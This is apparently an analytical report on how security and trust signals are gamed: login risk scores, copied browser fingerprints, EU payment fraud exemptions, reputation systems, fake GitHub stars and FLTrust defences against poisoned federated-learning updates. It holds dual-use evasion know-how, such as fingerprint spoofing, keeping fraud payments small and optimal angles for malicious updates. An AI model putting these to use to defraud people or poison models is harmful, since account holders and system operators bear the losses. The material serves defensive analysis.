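| A thief with the owner's browser | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| A thief with the owner's provider | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.00025 | No |
| A thief with both | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0000083 | No |

A thief who copies both features gets the same score as the owner. The formula assumes that attackers' features do not depend on whose account they attack. Freeman and colleagues consider this reasonable for indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker has not studied the victims. When a thief has studied the victim, the chance of seeing the victim's browser in the attack is close to 1, but the formula still uses the much lower figure for attackers in general.

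In LinkedIn's data, the 10% of logins with the most suspicious scores contained 89% of the known takeover attempts. Freeman and colleagues compared the score with a simpler rule, which flags any login from a country that is new to the account. That rule flagged 99% of the attempts in an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But it flagged only 6.7% of the logins by intruders who had taken over accounts, compared with 3.7% of legitimate logins. For those intruders, it was little better than picking logins at random. LinkedIn's existing defences already took the country into account, though, so the intruders who got in were mostly those whose country matched.

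### A year of logins at a Norwegian telecoms company

Wiefling and colleagues tested a version of the same score on a year of login data from Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company whose customers log in to see their bills and stored files. The data began in February 2020 and covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded and 18.8 million failed. The main tests used the network address and the browser, and left out p(A|x).

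The researchers considered four attackers, all with the right password. The naive attacker connects from anywhere in the world. The VPN attacker knows the victim's country, uses a relay to appear to be there, and uses a popular browser. The targeted attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser. The very targeted attacker has gathered everything available about one victim, perhaps with malware on the victim's computer.

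The first three are simulations built from failed logins from addresses on a public list of attack sources. For the fourth, the researchers replayed 87 real takeovers that Telenor's security team had identified. They set the threshold to catch a chosen share of each type of attacker and counted how often legitimate customers would have had to give a second proof. For a customer with 12 past logins, the table shows the median number of logins per request for a second proof.

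| Share of attackers asked for a second proof | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | never | 12 | 12 |

The more an attacker knows, the more often the service has to ask its customers for extra proof to catch the same share of attacks. The VPN and targeted columns are similar, probably because the simulation gave targeted attackers the addresses and browsers most common in failed logins rather than each victim's own. An attacker who copied the victim's address and browser would be harder to catch than the table suggests.

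The real takeovers were harder to catch than the simulated targeted attacks. If customers had been asked for more proof once every six logins, the score would have flagged 68 of the 87 real takeovers (78%), compared with 98% of the simulated targeted attackers. Catching 72 would have required asking customers once every 1.7 logins, and catching 78 would have required asking at every login, which would make the score unnecessary.

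Even so, 78% is far above the flag rate of roughly one login in six, so the score did much better than random selection against intruders who had succeeded. The figure may be too high, because the 87 cases include only takeovers that the security team noticed, and the team was less likely to notice an intruder whose login looked just like the owner's.

Infrequent users also have to give a second proof at more of their logins. To catch 99% of VPN or targeted attackers, the service had to ask daily users for one at about every fourth login, and people who logged in weekly or less almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues point out that browsers and addresses are more likely to change over a longer gap between logins. The formula adds to the effect because a customer who rarely logs in has a small p(u|L), which raises the score.

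Most attackers did not try to resemble the customer. About 97% of the identified attacks, some 2.2 million, came from outside the victim's country, and 58,000 came from inside it. The count depends on the list of known attack addresses, so it misses attackers who used unreported ones. But on these figures, even a crude country check would stop nearly all of the attacks.

Wiefling and colleagues also tried including records of failed logins in the score. Raising the score of accounts with many failed attempts helped detect the 87 takeovers but made the other three attackers harder to separate from customers. Raising it for addresses and browsers that appeared in many attacks worsened detection of all four. Attackers tend to use popular browsers, so honest people with those browsers began to look suspicious. Counting failed logins also lets a stranger who doesn't know a customer's password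 trigger extra checks for that customer.

### Copying the victim's browser

A website can read many details from a visitor's browser, such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the way the machine draws a test image. Together these details form a *browser fingerprint*, which often identifies a single device. Any website can collect this fingerprint, including a phishing site while it steals the visitor's password.

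Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022), in *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, tested whether a copied fingerprint would let a thief skip the second proof. They used their own accounts and two laptops, one as the victim's and the other as the thief's. Of 300 popular websites they examined by hand, only 16 used fingerprints to recognise a returning device. Most relied on cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser. But the 16 included two of the four banks and four of the eight tax services in the sample.

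The copy worked at 10 of the 16. Of the 14 that normally asked for a second factor on a new device, nine skipped it when given the copy. At the other one where it worked, an ad-blocking service, the copy stopped the email that warns the owner about a new device.

All six services that withstood the attack required a network address the account had used before. Looser checks gave much less protection. Two services accepted any address in the right city, which a thief can rent, and at three others a thief could fake the connection's location. At these services the fingerprint added little protection against a phisher, although it would still stop someone who had only a leaked password.

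Fingerprint checks also make logging in harder for people who protect their privacy. When Lin and colleagues used Brave, a browser that randomises the test image to prevent tracking, services that relied on the image asked for a second factor every time.

Phishers seem to have noticed the opportunity. Among phishing sites that imitated one of the vulnerable banks, 15 of 768 in the older data collected every detail needed to pass as the victim's device, compared with 74 of 330 in data from May 2020 to April 2021. Phishing against another bank, which also checked for a known address, fell sharply in 2020 while attacks on the vulnerable bank kept rising. Lin and colleagues suggest that phishers were moving to the easier target, but cannot establish the cause because they do not know when each bank introduced its checks.

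Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues (2023), in *Rods with Laser Beams*, examined 1.7 million phishing pages from December 2020 to August 2022 and found some form of fingerprinting on more than a quarter of them. The share doubled between the first month and the last. Some of these pages used fingerprints to recognise security companies' automated visitors and show them a harmless page, rather than to impersonate victims.

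### What a disguise costs

Criminals have sold the data and software needed to make a login look like the victim's, and their prices show roughly what it costs to fake the signal. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) describes an invitation-only Russian market that offered profiles of about 262,000 people. Malware on the victims' computers had collected their passwords, cookies and browser details, and the sellers said they kept the profiles up to date. Buyers also got software that made their own browser resemble the victim's. Prices ran from $0.70 to $96, with an average of $7.83, and half of the profiles cost $5 or less.

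Those prices cover both the passwords and the disguise, so Campobasso and Allodi estimated how much each part of a profile added to its price. A fingerprint taken directly from the victim's device, which makes the disguise more faithful, added between $0.55 and $1.31, depending on what else the calculation took into account. Access to a cryptocurrency account added $10 to $14, and access to a bank or payment account added $6 to $9, so buyers were paying mainly for the money behind the login.

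Sanchez-Rola and colleagues give a much larger difference, citing prices of up to $200 per person for data that include a fingerprint, against an average of $15 for stolen login details alone. This compares a maximum with an average, and the expensive profiles probably opened more valuable accounts. The one-dollar estimate adjusts for the contents of the profile, so it is the better guide. However, only 4.3% of the profiles had a fingerprint taken from the device, and for many of the others, the market's software could construct an approximate one from the rest of the stolen data. The estimate therefore measures the extra price of a more accurate fingerprint, and is little evidence of what buyers would have paid if the alternative were no disguise at all.

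These were asking prices, and the researchers bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so they could not test how well the disguises worked. Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, tracked sales on the same market for 161 days in 2021, which they could do because the market removed each profile from display after selling it. The average asking price in their sample had risen to about $21, and the profiles that sold cost $26 on average. They estimate that buyers took 20,000 to 28,000 profiles within a day of listing, for a total of $540,000 to $715,000.

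Buyers cared much more about the victim's country than about the price. North Americans made up 12% of the profiles on offer but about 35% of those sold. Price explained about 3% of the variation in what sold, and the wealth of the victim's country explained 9%. Having to pay a few dollars to defeat the signal evidently did not deter buyers who expected to reach a bank account.

The same few dollars per attempt are too expensive for bulk attacks. Buying a $5 profile for each of the 2.2 million foreign attempts at Telenor would have cost $11 million, and most attempts with leaked passwords fail anyway. The signal therefore protects accounts that are worth less to a thief than the price of a profile, but gives little protection to accounts worth hundreds of dollars.

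Both papers hide the market's name, but Campobasso's conference slides identify it as Genesis Market. According to Krebs on Security, a cybercrime news site, the market's slogan advertised infected computers with "logs, cookies, and their real fingerprints". On 4 and 5 April 2023, police in 13 countries arrested more than 100 suspects and searched 200 properties, according to Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. The Dutch Police said the market had by then listed over 1.5 million infected computers. The Record, another cybersecurity news site, reported that the platform was later up for sale. Closing a market makes stolen fingerprints scarcer without any change to the login page, but only until buyers find another supplier. Phishers who collect victims' fingerprints themselves don't need a supplier.

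### Signals that are harder to fake

Using a signal that the visitor's browser does not control makes an attack harder. Wiefling and colleagues examined one such signal, the round-trip time, which is how long the visitor's device takes to answer a message from the server. A visitor can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a thief in another country who connects through a relay near the victim still answers late. To answer in time, the thief needs a device in the right area.

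Telenor had recorded a version of this measurement for 5.1 million login attempts from mobile phones. When the researchers replaced the full network address with the round-trip time, keeping the provider and country, the score worked almost as well. Targeted attackers scored on average 68.5 times as high as legitimate customers, compared with 70.3 times with the full address.

Round-trip times are imprecise on phones, with a standard deviation of 290 milliseconds within a typical country. A signal in optical fibre can reach a point about 100 kilometres away and return in one millisecond, so a single slow response may reflect a poor mobile connection instead of a distant thief. The researchers found differences between countries by taking medians over many logins, and they expect better results from desktop computers and from several measurements per login. Wiefling and colleagues believe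 that round-trip times would expose buyers on markets like Genesis, who hide behind relays. The times would be less useful against a thief who operates the victim's infected computer directly, because that computer is in the expected location.

The other strong check is to require a network address that the account has used before. This defeated the copied fingerprints in every case that Lin and colleagues tested, but it also flags every customer who travels or changes provider. Requiring a cookie from an earlier visit stops a phisher who has only a password and a fingerprint, but not someone with a Genesis profile, since those profiles included the victims' cookies.

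### A second factor for everyone

The more thorough fix is to require a second factor at every login, however ordinary the login looks. Lin and colleagues recommend making this the default, especially for valuable accounts, and letting customers turn it off. Only eight of the vulnerable services offered a second factor at every login, and customers had to find the setting and switch it on. During the study, one trading service began enabling the second factor by default for new customers but left existing accounts unchanged.

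A second factor can fail too, because some phishing sites pass the victim's code to the real service while the victim is still typing. But if the service ends sessions quickly, the thief has to trick the victim again to get back in, whereas a copied fingerprint can keep working for months. Lin and colleagues cite a study of more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, in which second factors tied to a device blocked over 94% of the attempts that began with phishing.

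The second proof also has to be something the thief lacks. In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) tested Google, Amazon and Facebook from the outside in late 2022, using a small number of invented accounts. After some unusual logins, Amazon asked for the password again and for the solution to a puzzle meant to show that the visitor was human. Anyone who has stolen the password can provide both. In several tests, Google required an extra check only if the account's owner had given a phone number at signup, so two customers who behaved identically had different protection.

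The main argument against asking everyone for more proof at every login is that customers are impatient. For organisations that will not accept the inconvenience permanently, Campobasso and Allodi suggest watching criminal markets and temporarily requiring a second factor from all staff whenever profiles with access to the organisation appear there. Organisations would have to act fast, because 58% of the sales that the researchers observed over six days took place on the first day.

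A service that asks everyone for a second factor can still score how unusual each login looks, and use that score to refuse the login or ask for another proof. An attacker who imitates the owner's browser then avoids the extra check, but still needs the second factor, such as the owner's phone.

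## Payments that skip a check when the fraud score is low

A website can decide for itself how unusual a login must look before it asks for more than a password. Payment companies in Europe, by contrast, must by default ask customers who pay online for a second proof of identity, and may skip it only in cases that the law lists. One of those cases is a payment that the company's own software scores as low-risk.

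The default check, *strong customer authentication*, requires payers to prove who they are with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). For an online payment, this produces a code that works only for that amount and that payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to send money elsewhere. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, which has applied since September 2019.

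### The payment's score and the company's fraud rate

The exemption for low-risk payments, known as *transaction risk analysis*, sets conditions for both the payment and the company. The company's software has to score each payment in real time, using the customer's past spending among other things, and must find no warning sign such as malware, an unusual device or an abnormal location. The payment must also be below a ceiling, which is higher for companies with less fraud:

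| Largest payment the company may exempt | Highest permitted fraud rate, cards | Highest permitted fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A credit transfer is a payment sent directly from one bank account to another. A company's fraud rate for each type of payment is the value of its fraudulent remote payments over 90 days, divided by the value of all its remote payments of that type over the same period. Stolen money counts even if the company later recovers it. A company whose fraud rate for cards is above 0.13%, or €130 in every €100,000, can't use this exemption for any card payment.

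The level of protection therefore depends on two signals, the payment's fraud score and the company's fraud rate. A fraudster can lower the score by imitating the customer's usual behaviour, much as buyers of stolen browser profiles did with logins. The fraud rate is much harder to lower, because every successful fraud that someone reports raises it. A fraudster who finds a way to get low scores and uses it often enough will eventually make the company lose the exemption.

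The company is better placed to lower the second signal dishonestly, by undercounting fraud. It also has a motive, since an extra step at checkout can lose it a sale. The regulation therefore requires an audit of the scoring model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. An outside auditor must do this audit in the first year and at least every three years after that.

This kind of feedback suits payment fraud because the fraud is common, each case is fairly small, and victims have a reason to report it. An airport could not rely on such feedback for its passenger profile, because it would learn that the profile had failed only after successful attacks.

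### How much fraud the feedback allows

In an invented example, a company handles €100 million of remote card payments per quarter, of which €50,000 is fraud. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250 from the check. Fraudsters then learn how to get low scores and steal another €30,000 per quarter, which raises the rate to 0.08%.

The company has to tell its regulator immediately that its fraud rate is over the 0.06% limit, and explain what it will do about it. But it can keep exempting payments between €100 and €250 until the rate has exceeded the limit for two consecutive quarters. By then the fraudsters have taken an extra €60,000. They can carry on with payments below €100, because the limit for those is 0.13%.

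If the fraudsters had taken only an extra €10,000 per quarter, the rate would have stayed at the 0.06% limit and the company could have kept the exemption indefinitely. The feedback roughly caps sustained losses but allows any fraud below the cap.

The rate also includes payments that customers did authenticate, which can hide a problem among the exempted ones. In the example, if exempted payments make up a fifth of the total value and authenticated payments have a fraud rate of 0.04%, the exempted ones can reach a rate of 0.14% before the overall rate passes 0.06%. The regulation requires companies to record the fraud rate for each exemption separately, but the automatic cut-off uses the overall rate.

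A company that loses the exemption can regain it after one quarter with its fraud rate at or below the limit. It doesn't have to show that its scoring has improved, and the rate may have fallen only because more customers had to authenticate. Once the exemption is restored, fraudsters who know how to get low scores could return, and at worst they could use it in two quarters out of every three.

A company can lower its score threshold on the day it notices an attack, though, without waiting for the regulator. It has some financial reason to do so, because a payment company that skips authentication becomes liable for unauthorised payments. It is less clear how strong that incentive is in practice. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, the latest joint study by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that customers bore 38% of losses from all types of card fraud in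 2024, but it does not give a separate figure for exempted payments.

A card payment involves the customer's bank and the merchant's bank. The EBA has confirmed that only the bank applying the exemption needs a fraud rate below the limit. That bank does not need to know the other's rate. A merchant's bank with little fraud can therefore exempt payments from customers whose bank has a lot of fraud.

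### Fraud with and without authentication

Reported payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Cards accounted for €1.3 billion of the 2024 total, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. Remote payments made up about 28% of the value of card payments but around 83% of card fraud.

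Card payments within the area had about twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it, both by value and by number. When the merchant's bank was outside the area, where the law may not require authentication, the fraud rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

For credit transfers, by contrast, authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate. Banks mostly skip authentication for transfers that thieves have little chance of exploiting, such as those between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. Customers authenticate the larger and riskier transfers, which attract more fraud. The EBA and ECB therefore do not take the higher rate to mean that authentication fails.

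The same selection affects the card figures, because companies choose which payments to exempt partly on the basis that they look safe. The exempted group would therefore have had less fraud than the rest if everyone had authenticated, which makes authentication look less useful than it is. On the other hand, the unauthenticated group includes payments that never went through a risk analysis, such as merchant-initiated subscription charges, and these may be riskier for other reasons. Fraudsters may also target payments where they expect no second check. These effects cannot be separated in the totals, so the twofold difference does not measure how much fraud authentication prevents.

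The breakdown by exemption is more informative. It gives these amounts of fraud per €100,000 of remote card payments in 2024, rounded to the nearest €10:

| Reason for skipping authentication | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | €30 | €20 |
| Transaction risk analysis | €90 | €80 |
| Low value | €100 | €110 |
| Recurring payment | €140 | €130 |
| Payment initiated by the merchant | €150 | €120 |

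Fraud on all remote card payments was €91 per €100,000, and the payments that companies exempted because of a low score had about the same rate. The EBA and ECB note that most exempted remote payments have more fraud than card payments overall, and suggest that fraudsters may be targeting commonly used exemptions. But the overall rate, €33 per €100,000, includes payments in shops, where fraud is much rarer.

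That could mean that the scores pick out unusually safe payments but skipping the check cancels the advantage. The scores could also be poor, or fraudsters could have learned to get low ones. The €91 average is a generous comparison too, because it includes payments to merchants outside the area, where fraud is far more common. Companies used risk analysis for about 29% of the remote card payments that skipped authentication in 2024, more than any other exemption, so it is worth finding out which explanation is right.

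A company could measure how much fraud the exemption allows by authenticating a small random sample of its low-scoring payments and comparing their fraud rate with that of the rest. Because the sample is random, the two groups would otherwise be comparable. The extra checks would also stop some attackers with low scores.

An average company would probably not be allowed to exempt large payments, because a fraud rate of 0.091% is above the limit for €250 and far above the limit for €500. The comparison is rough because the legal calculation leaves out some payments that the 0.091% figure includes, such as those that merchants initiate.

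### What it takes to fool a fraud score

In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (2018), Carminati and colleagues tested how easily fraudsters could get low scores from BankSealer, which learns customers' spending habits and flags departures from them. They used data from a large Italian bank and assumed that attackers knew how BankSealer's models were built. Attackers who imitated a customer's habits could avoid detection, but this took effort and limited what they could steal.

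*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) also used Italian banking data. It compared attackers who knew different amounts about the bank's model. None could test payments on the model directly, but they could practise on a substitute, because a payment that fools one model often fools another trained for the same purpose. The attacks succeeded in most cases, so keeping the bank's model secret and blocking trial payments gave less protection than one might expect.

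Lunghi and colleagues point out in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) that the main earlier studies had attacked the same system, BankSealer. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and it needs less prior knowledge than earlier attacks. It was effective against two detection systems, on real and synthetic data. This is good evidence that the weakness isn't limited to BankSealer, but failed attempts matter less in an experiment than they do for a thief, who may lose a stolen card each time the bank refuses a payment.

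The main drawback of imitating a customer's habits is that the thief can take only what that customer might plausibly spend, so a frugal customer's account is worth less to a careful thief than a big spender's. Even with a perfect score, a payment can skip the check only if it is no more than €500, and the limit is usually lower.

A thief who makes smaller payments to look less suspicious can still take more in total. Suppose the thief keeps using a card until the bank stops a payment and blocks the card. If each payment of *m* euros gets through with probability *s*, the thief takes *ms*/(1 − *s*) on average. With invented numbers, payments of €400 that succeed 30% of the time bring in about €171, while payments of €90 that succeed 80% of the time bring in €360, about twice as much.

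This assumes that each payment has the same chance of success. A good fraud score would rise as the payments accumulated, and a bank can also set a limit that doesn't depend on the score. If the bank required authentication for any payment that would bring the unauthenticated total to €200 or more, the thief could make at most two payments of €90, and the expected total would fall to about €130.

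There is a little evidence that real fraudsters keep amounts down. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, compared with €2,155 for a fraudulent credit transfer. The EBA and ECB suggest that small card frauds may be attempts to avoid detection or authentication, but cards often have lower spending limits than bank accounts, which would produce the same pattern. The average card fraud was also about twice as large as the average card payment (€36), so fraudsters as a group evidently did not keep to typical amounts.

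### Splitting payments to stay below a threshold

European law sets a running limit on its low-value exemption, which covers remote payments of up to €30. The customer must authenticate again once the exempted payments pass €100 in total or five in number, depending on which count the company uses. A thief therefore gains very little by splitting a large payment into small ones. The exemption for risk analysis has no running limit and relies on the score to detect an unusual series of payments.

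The United States dealt with splitting differently in its rules on cash. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The signal is the amount, and the threshold is public, so a customer can stay below it without studying a model or sending trial payments. Splitting a large deposit into several smaller ones takes only extra time.

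Banks add up cash transactions that they know one person made on the same day, but this misses some split transactions. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. This offence, called *structuring*, applies even if the money is legal. Deposits that keep a customer below the threshold can now be evidence of a crime, and banks must also report suspicious patterns involving smaller amounts.

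Splitting up a transaction is an offence, called structuring, only if the person meant to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had split up the money for a gambling debt, because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove that knowledge the same year.

Making manipulation a crime discourages it without improving the signal. The penalty matters most to people who have something to lose and are not already committing a worse offence. It would do little to deter a card thief, who already faces prosecution for fraud.

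Laws against structuring, which means keeping deposits small to avoid a reporting threshold, can also punish people the threshold was not meant to catch. A shopkeeper may regularly deposit $9,000 because that is what the shop takes in, or split deposits just to avoid paperwork. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 278 investigations in which tax officials had seized money for suspected structuring, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. In 2019 Congress barred the tax authority from seizing money for structuring unless it came from an illegal source or the owner had structured it to hide some other crime.

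### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace the law behind its authentication rules. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

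Zammit and Savona of the law firm WH Partners say the new text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions, including the one for risk analysis. The tiers could still change. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect new technical standards on authentication, monitoring and exemptions 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Companies must follow the present tiers until the new rules apply.

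Strong authentication does not stop fraud in which someone tricks the customer into paying, because the customer has the right phone and password and passes the check. Such cases made up about 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud, so banks had much less financial reason to prevent it than if they had borne the losses themselves.

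Under the new regulation, a bank must refund a consumer who was tricked by someone impersonating the bank, using what appeared to be its phone number, email address or other channel. The customer has to report the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. This gives the bank a reason to improve its scoring, and it takes the loss much sooner than it would face a cut-off after two bad quarters. But the rule does not cover fraudsters who pretend to be a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser.

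Customers will also be able to set their own spending limits for each payment method. If a customer raises a limit by phone or in an app, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default, which gives a customer deceived by a fraudulent caller time to realise it. Customers can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change also takes effect only after the existing delay.

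## Trust scores earned through past behaviour or agreement

Online marketplaces and file-sharing networks score participants on their past behaviour, whereas a fraud score rates a single payment. On the auction site eBay, for example, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. A seller with good ratings gets more business, and buyers check less carefully before they pay. Anyone can raise their score by behaving well, as intended, but a seller can earn trust honestly on small sales and then use it for one large fraud.

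Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller delivers 40 items at $5 each and then takes $400 for a camera that never arrives. If the site counts all ratings equally, 40 of the seller's 41 ratings are good, a score of 98%. If it weights ratings by sale price, the score is 33%, because honest sales made up only $200 of the $600 total. At a 25% profit margin, the honest sales that built the seller's reputation also earned $50, so the cost of influence was negative.

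*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested this strategy in a simulated marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate plan. Buyers found out only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. The table gives the planners' profit as a percentage of an honest seller's under five published trust systems.

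| How the system builds trust | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Cheats, then opens a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Each buyer's own experience only | 146% | 5,573% |
| All buyers' ratings pooled (Beta) | 126% | 229% |
| Own experience first, then others' ratings (TRAVOS) | 225% | 310% |
| Own experience first, then a network of neighbours (Yu and Singh) | 200% | 263% |
| A stake of trust in proportion to each sale (Basic Trunits) | 35% | 292% |

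Sellers who cheated only on large sales did better than honest sellers under four of the five systems. The exception was Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own earlier design, in which a seller must stake more trust on a more valuable sale and loses the stake by cheating. But that system gave each new seller a starting balance of trust, so cheats could use up the balance, abandon the account and open another.

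The simulation was a difficult test in some ways, since new accounts were free and a third of all sellers planned to cheat, but it also assumed that every buyer rated honestly, which made the test easier. None of the five systems deters a seller who is about to leave the market and no longer needs a reputation.

### EigenTrust

Real raters also lie, and a group of cheats can give one another top marks. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed weighting each opinion by the reputation of whoever holds it. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where malicious computers answered requests with fake or broken files. It works as follows:

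1. Each computer takes the number of good downloads it has had from another computer, subtracts the number of bad ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these figures by their total, so that its opinions add up to 1. Nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous scores.
3. Each computer's trust value is the sum of the others' opinions of it, weighted by their own trust values. The network repeats the calculation until the values settle.
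4. In every repetition, a fixed share of the trust goes to a few computers that the network trusts from the start, such as those of its designers.

In symbols, the new trust values are (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*, where *t* holds the current values, *C* holds the opinions, *p* specifies how trust is divided among the computers trusted from the start, and *a* is the fixed share. Without that share, trust that entered a group whose members endorsed only one another would never leave it.

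In simulations where 40% of the computers colluded, about 87% of downloads were bad without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Most of that 10% came from honest users' mistakes, such as continuing to share a bad file they had downloaded. The colluders raised the share of bad downloads to 28% by sending good files half of the time.

The malicious computers needed even less effort when they divided the work. Some of them, the "spies", sent only good files and assigned all their trust to partners that sent only bad ones. With 500 good uploads, the group achieved about 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as colluders that mixed good and bad files achieved with the same effort. The spies' records stayed clean, so there were no grounds for lowering their trust scores.

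Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not deal with someone who puts a virus in one of every 100 files. As with the $400 camera, a count of good and bad transactions leaves out how much damage each bad one does.

### Cheap identities

A reputation system also needs a way to verify that two accounts belong to different people, because one participant can pose as many (a *Sybil attack*). Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that computers on a large network cannot verify this among themselves under realistic conditions.

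A system can test whether strangers are distinct by giving each a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a computational puzzle. But someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as 50 participants. The tests also have to take place simultaneously, because otherwise one machine can solve puzzles one after another and gain an unlimited number of identities.

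A system can accept newcomers when enough existing members vouch for them. If three members are enough, an attacker who has gained three identities can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large system needs a trusted authority to certify identities, although the authority may be implicit, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses.

When identities are easy to create, a cheat can discard a bad record, as Kerr and Cohen's sellers did, and can also manufacture a good one. EigenTrust resists manufactured records fairly well, because fake accounts that praise one another gain little unless a trusted computer gives them some of its trust. It is more vulnerable to discarded records, because it directs 10% of downloads to computers with no trust, to give newcomers a chance. An attacker with thousands of fresh identities can take nearly all of that traffic,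 leaving honest newcomers no chance to earn trust.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring each new user to solve a puzzle that only a human can solve. Each identity then takes more effort to create, but someone willing to solve many puzzles can still create many identities. A marketplace could instead check the legal identity of its sellers, or an AI company that of customers who want a restricted model. This sets a firmer limit on how many identities one person can hold, but honest users lose their anonymity.

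### Bought stars on GitHub

Reputation fraud is common enough to measure. On GitHub, the main website for sharing software code, users can star projects, and developers often consider star counts when choosing software. Dealers sell stars in batches, typically of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the site's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short time of one another.

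One study found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with campaigns to buy stars. This activity surged in 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malware. One project looked like a blockchain application but contained code that stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake.

When tested on a malware campaign that others had already confirmed, the detector found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. It can also mistake real users for fake ones, since some people star one project and never come back. Fake accounts also star popular projects that have bought no stars, apparently to look normal. If GitHub penalised every project with fake stars, it would punish some innocent ones, and a project could harm a competitor by buying stars for it.

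Projects that bought stars to seem popular benefited for less than two months, after which the fake stars became a liability. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) found a similar pattern on Amazon, where buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating. But a short-lived boost is enough for malware, which only has to attract victims until GitHub deletes it.

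### How FLTrust scores agreement

A trust score can measure agreement instead of history. In *federated learning*, many devices, called clients, train one shared model without handing over their data. Google, for example, has used it to predict the next word on Android keyboards. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an *update*, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the result. With a plain average, a single malicious client can move the model anywhere by sending a large enough update.

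Earlier defences compared the updates with one another and discarded outliers. This works badly when the attacker controls many of the participants, which is possible because one laptop can imitate many phones. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each update with one that the server computes from a small dataset, which the server's owner has collected and checked. About 100 examples are usually enough.

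An update has a direction and a length, like an arrow. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the current model on the clean dataset, which gives a reference update *g*₀.
2. For each client's update *gᵢ*, it computes the cosine of the angle to the reference, *cᵢ* = (*gᵢ* · *g*₀) / (‖*gᵢ*‖ ‖*g*₀‖). The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
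3. It sets the client's trust score to max(0, *cᵢ*), so negative values become zero.
4. It rescales every update to the length of the reference, so nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
5. It takes the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and moves the model in that direction.

A client's influence rises smoothly with its score. The server calculates the scores from scratch in every round, so a client cannot build up trust and exploit it later.

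### An illustration of partial agreement

Suppose that 80 of 100 clients are honest and send updates that match the reference exactly, so each has a trust score of 1. The other 20 all send the same malicious update, at 45 degrees to the reference, and score 0.707. (The numbers are invented.) The scores add up to 80 + 20 × 0.707 = 94.1. Each malicious update also has a sideways component of 0.707 times the reference length, so the average moves sideways by

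20 × 0.707 × 0.707 / 94.1 = 0.106

of the reference length. Without the trust scores, the same updates would push it by 0.141.

If the 20 malicious clients sent updates directly opposed to the reference, they would get no weight. They do best by partly agreeing with it, at an angle of about 47 degrees in this example. A graded score therefore limits an attacker's influence without removing it.

Honest updates rarely match the reference so closely, because clients have different data. If the honest clients' cosine similarity to the reference is only 0.3, and their differences from it cancel out, the 20 malicious clients hold 37% of the total trust and the sideways push grows to 0.26. The score measures similarity to the reference, so an attacker who can guess the reference may outscore honest clients.

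### The original experiments

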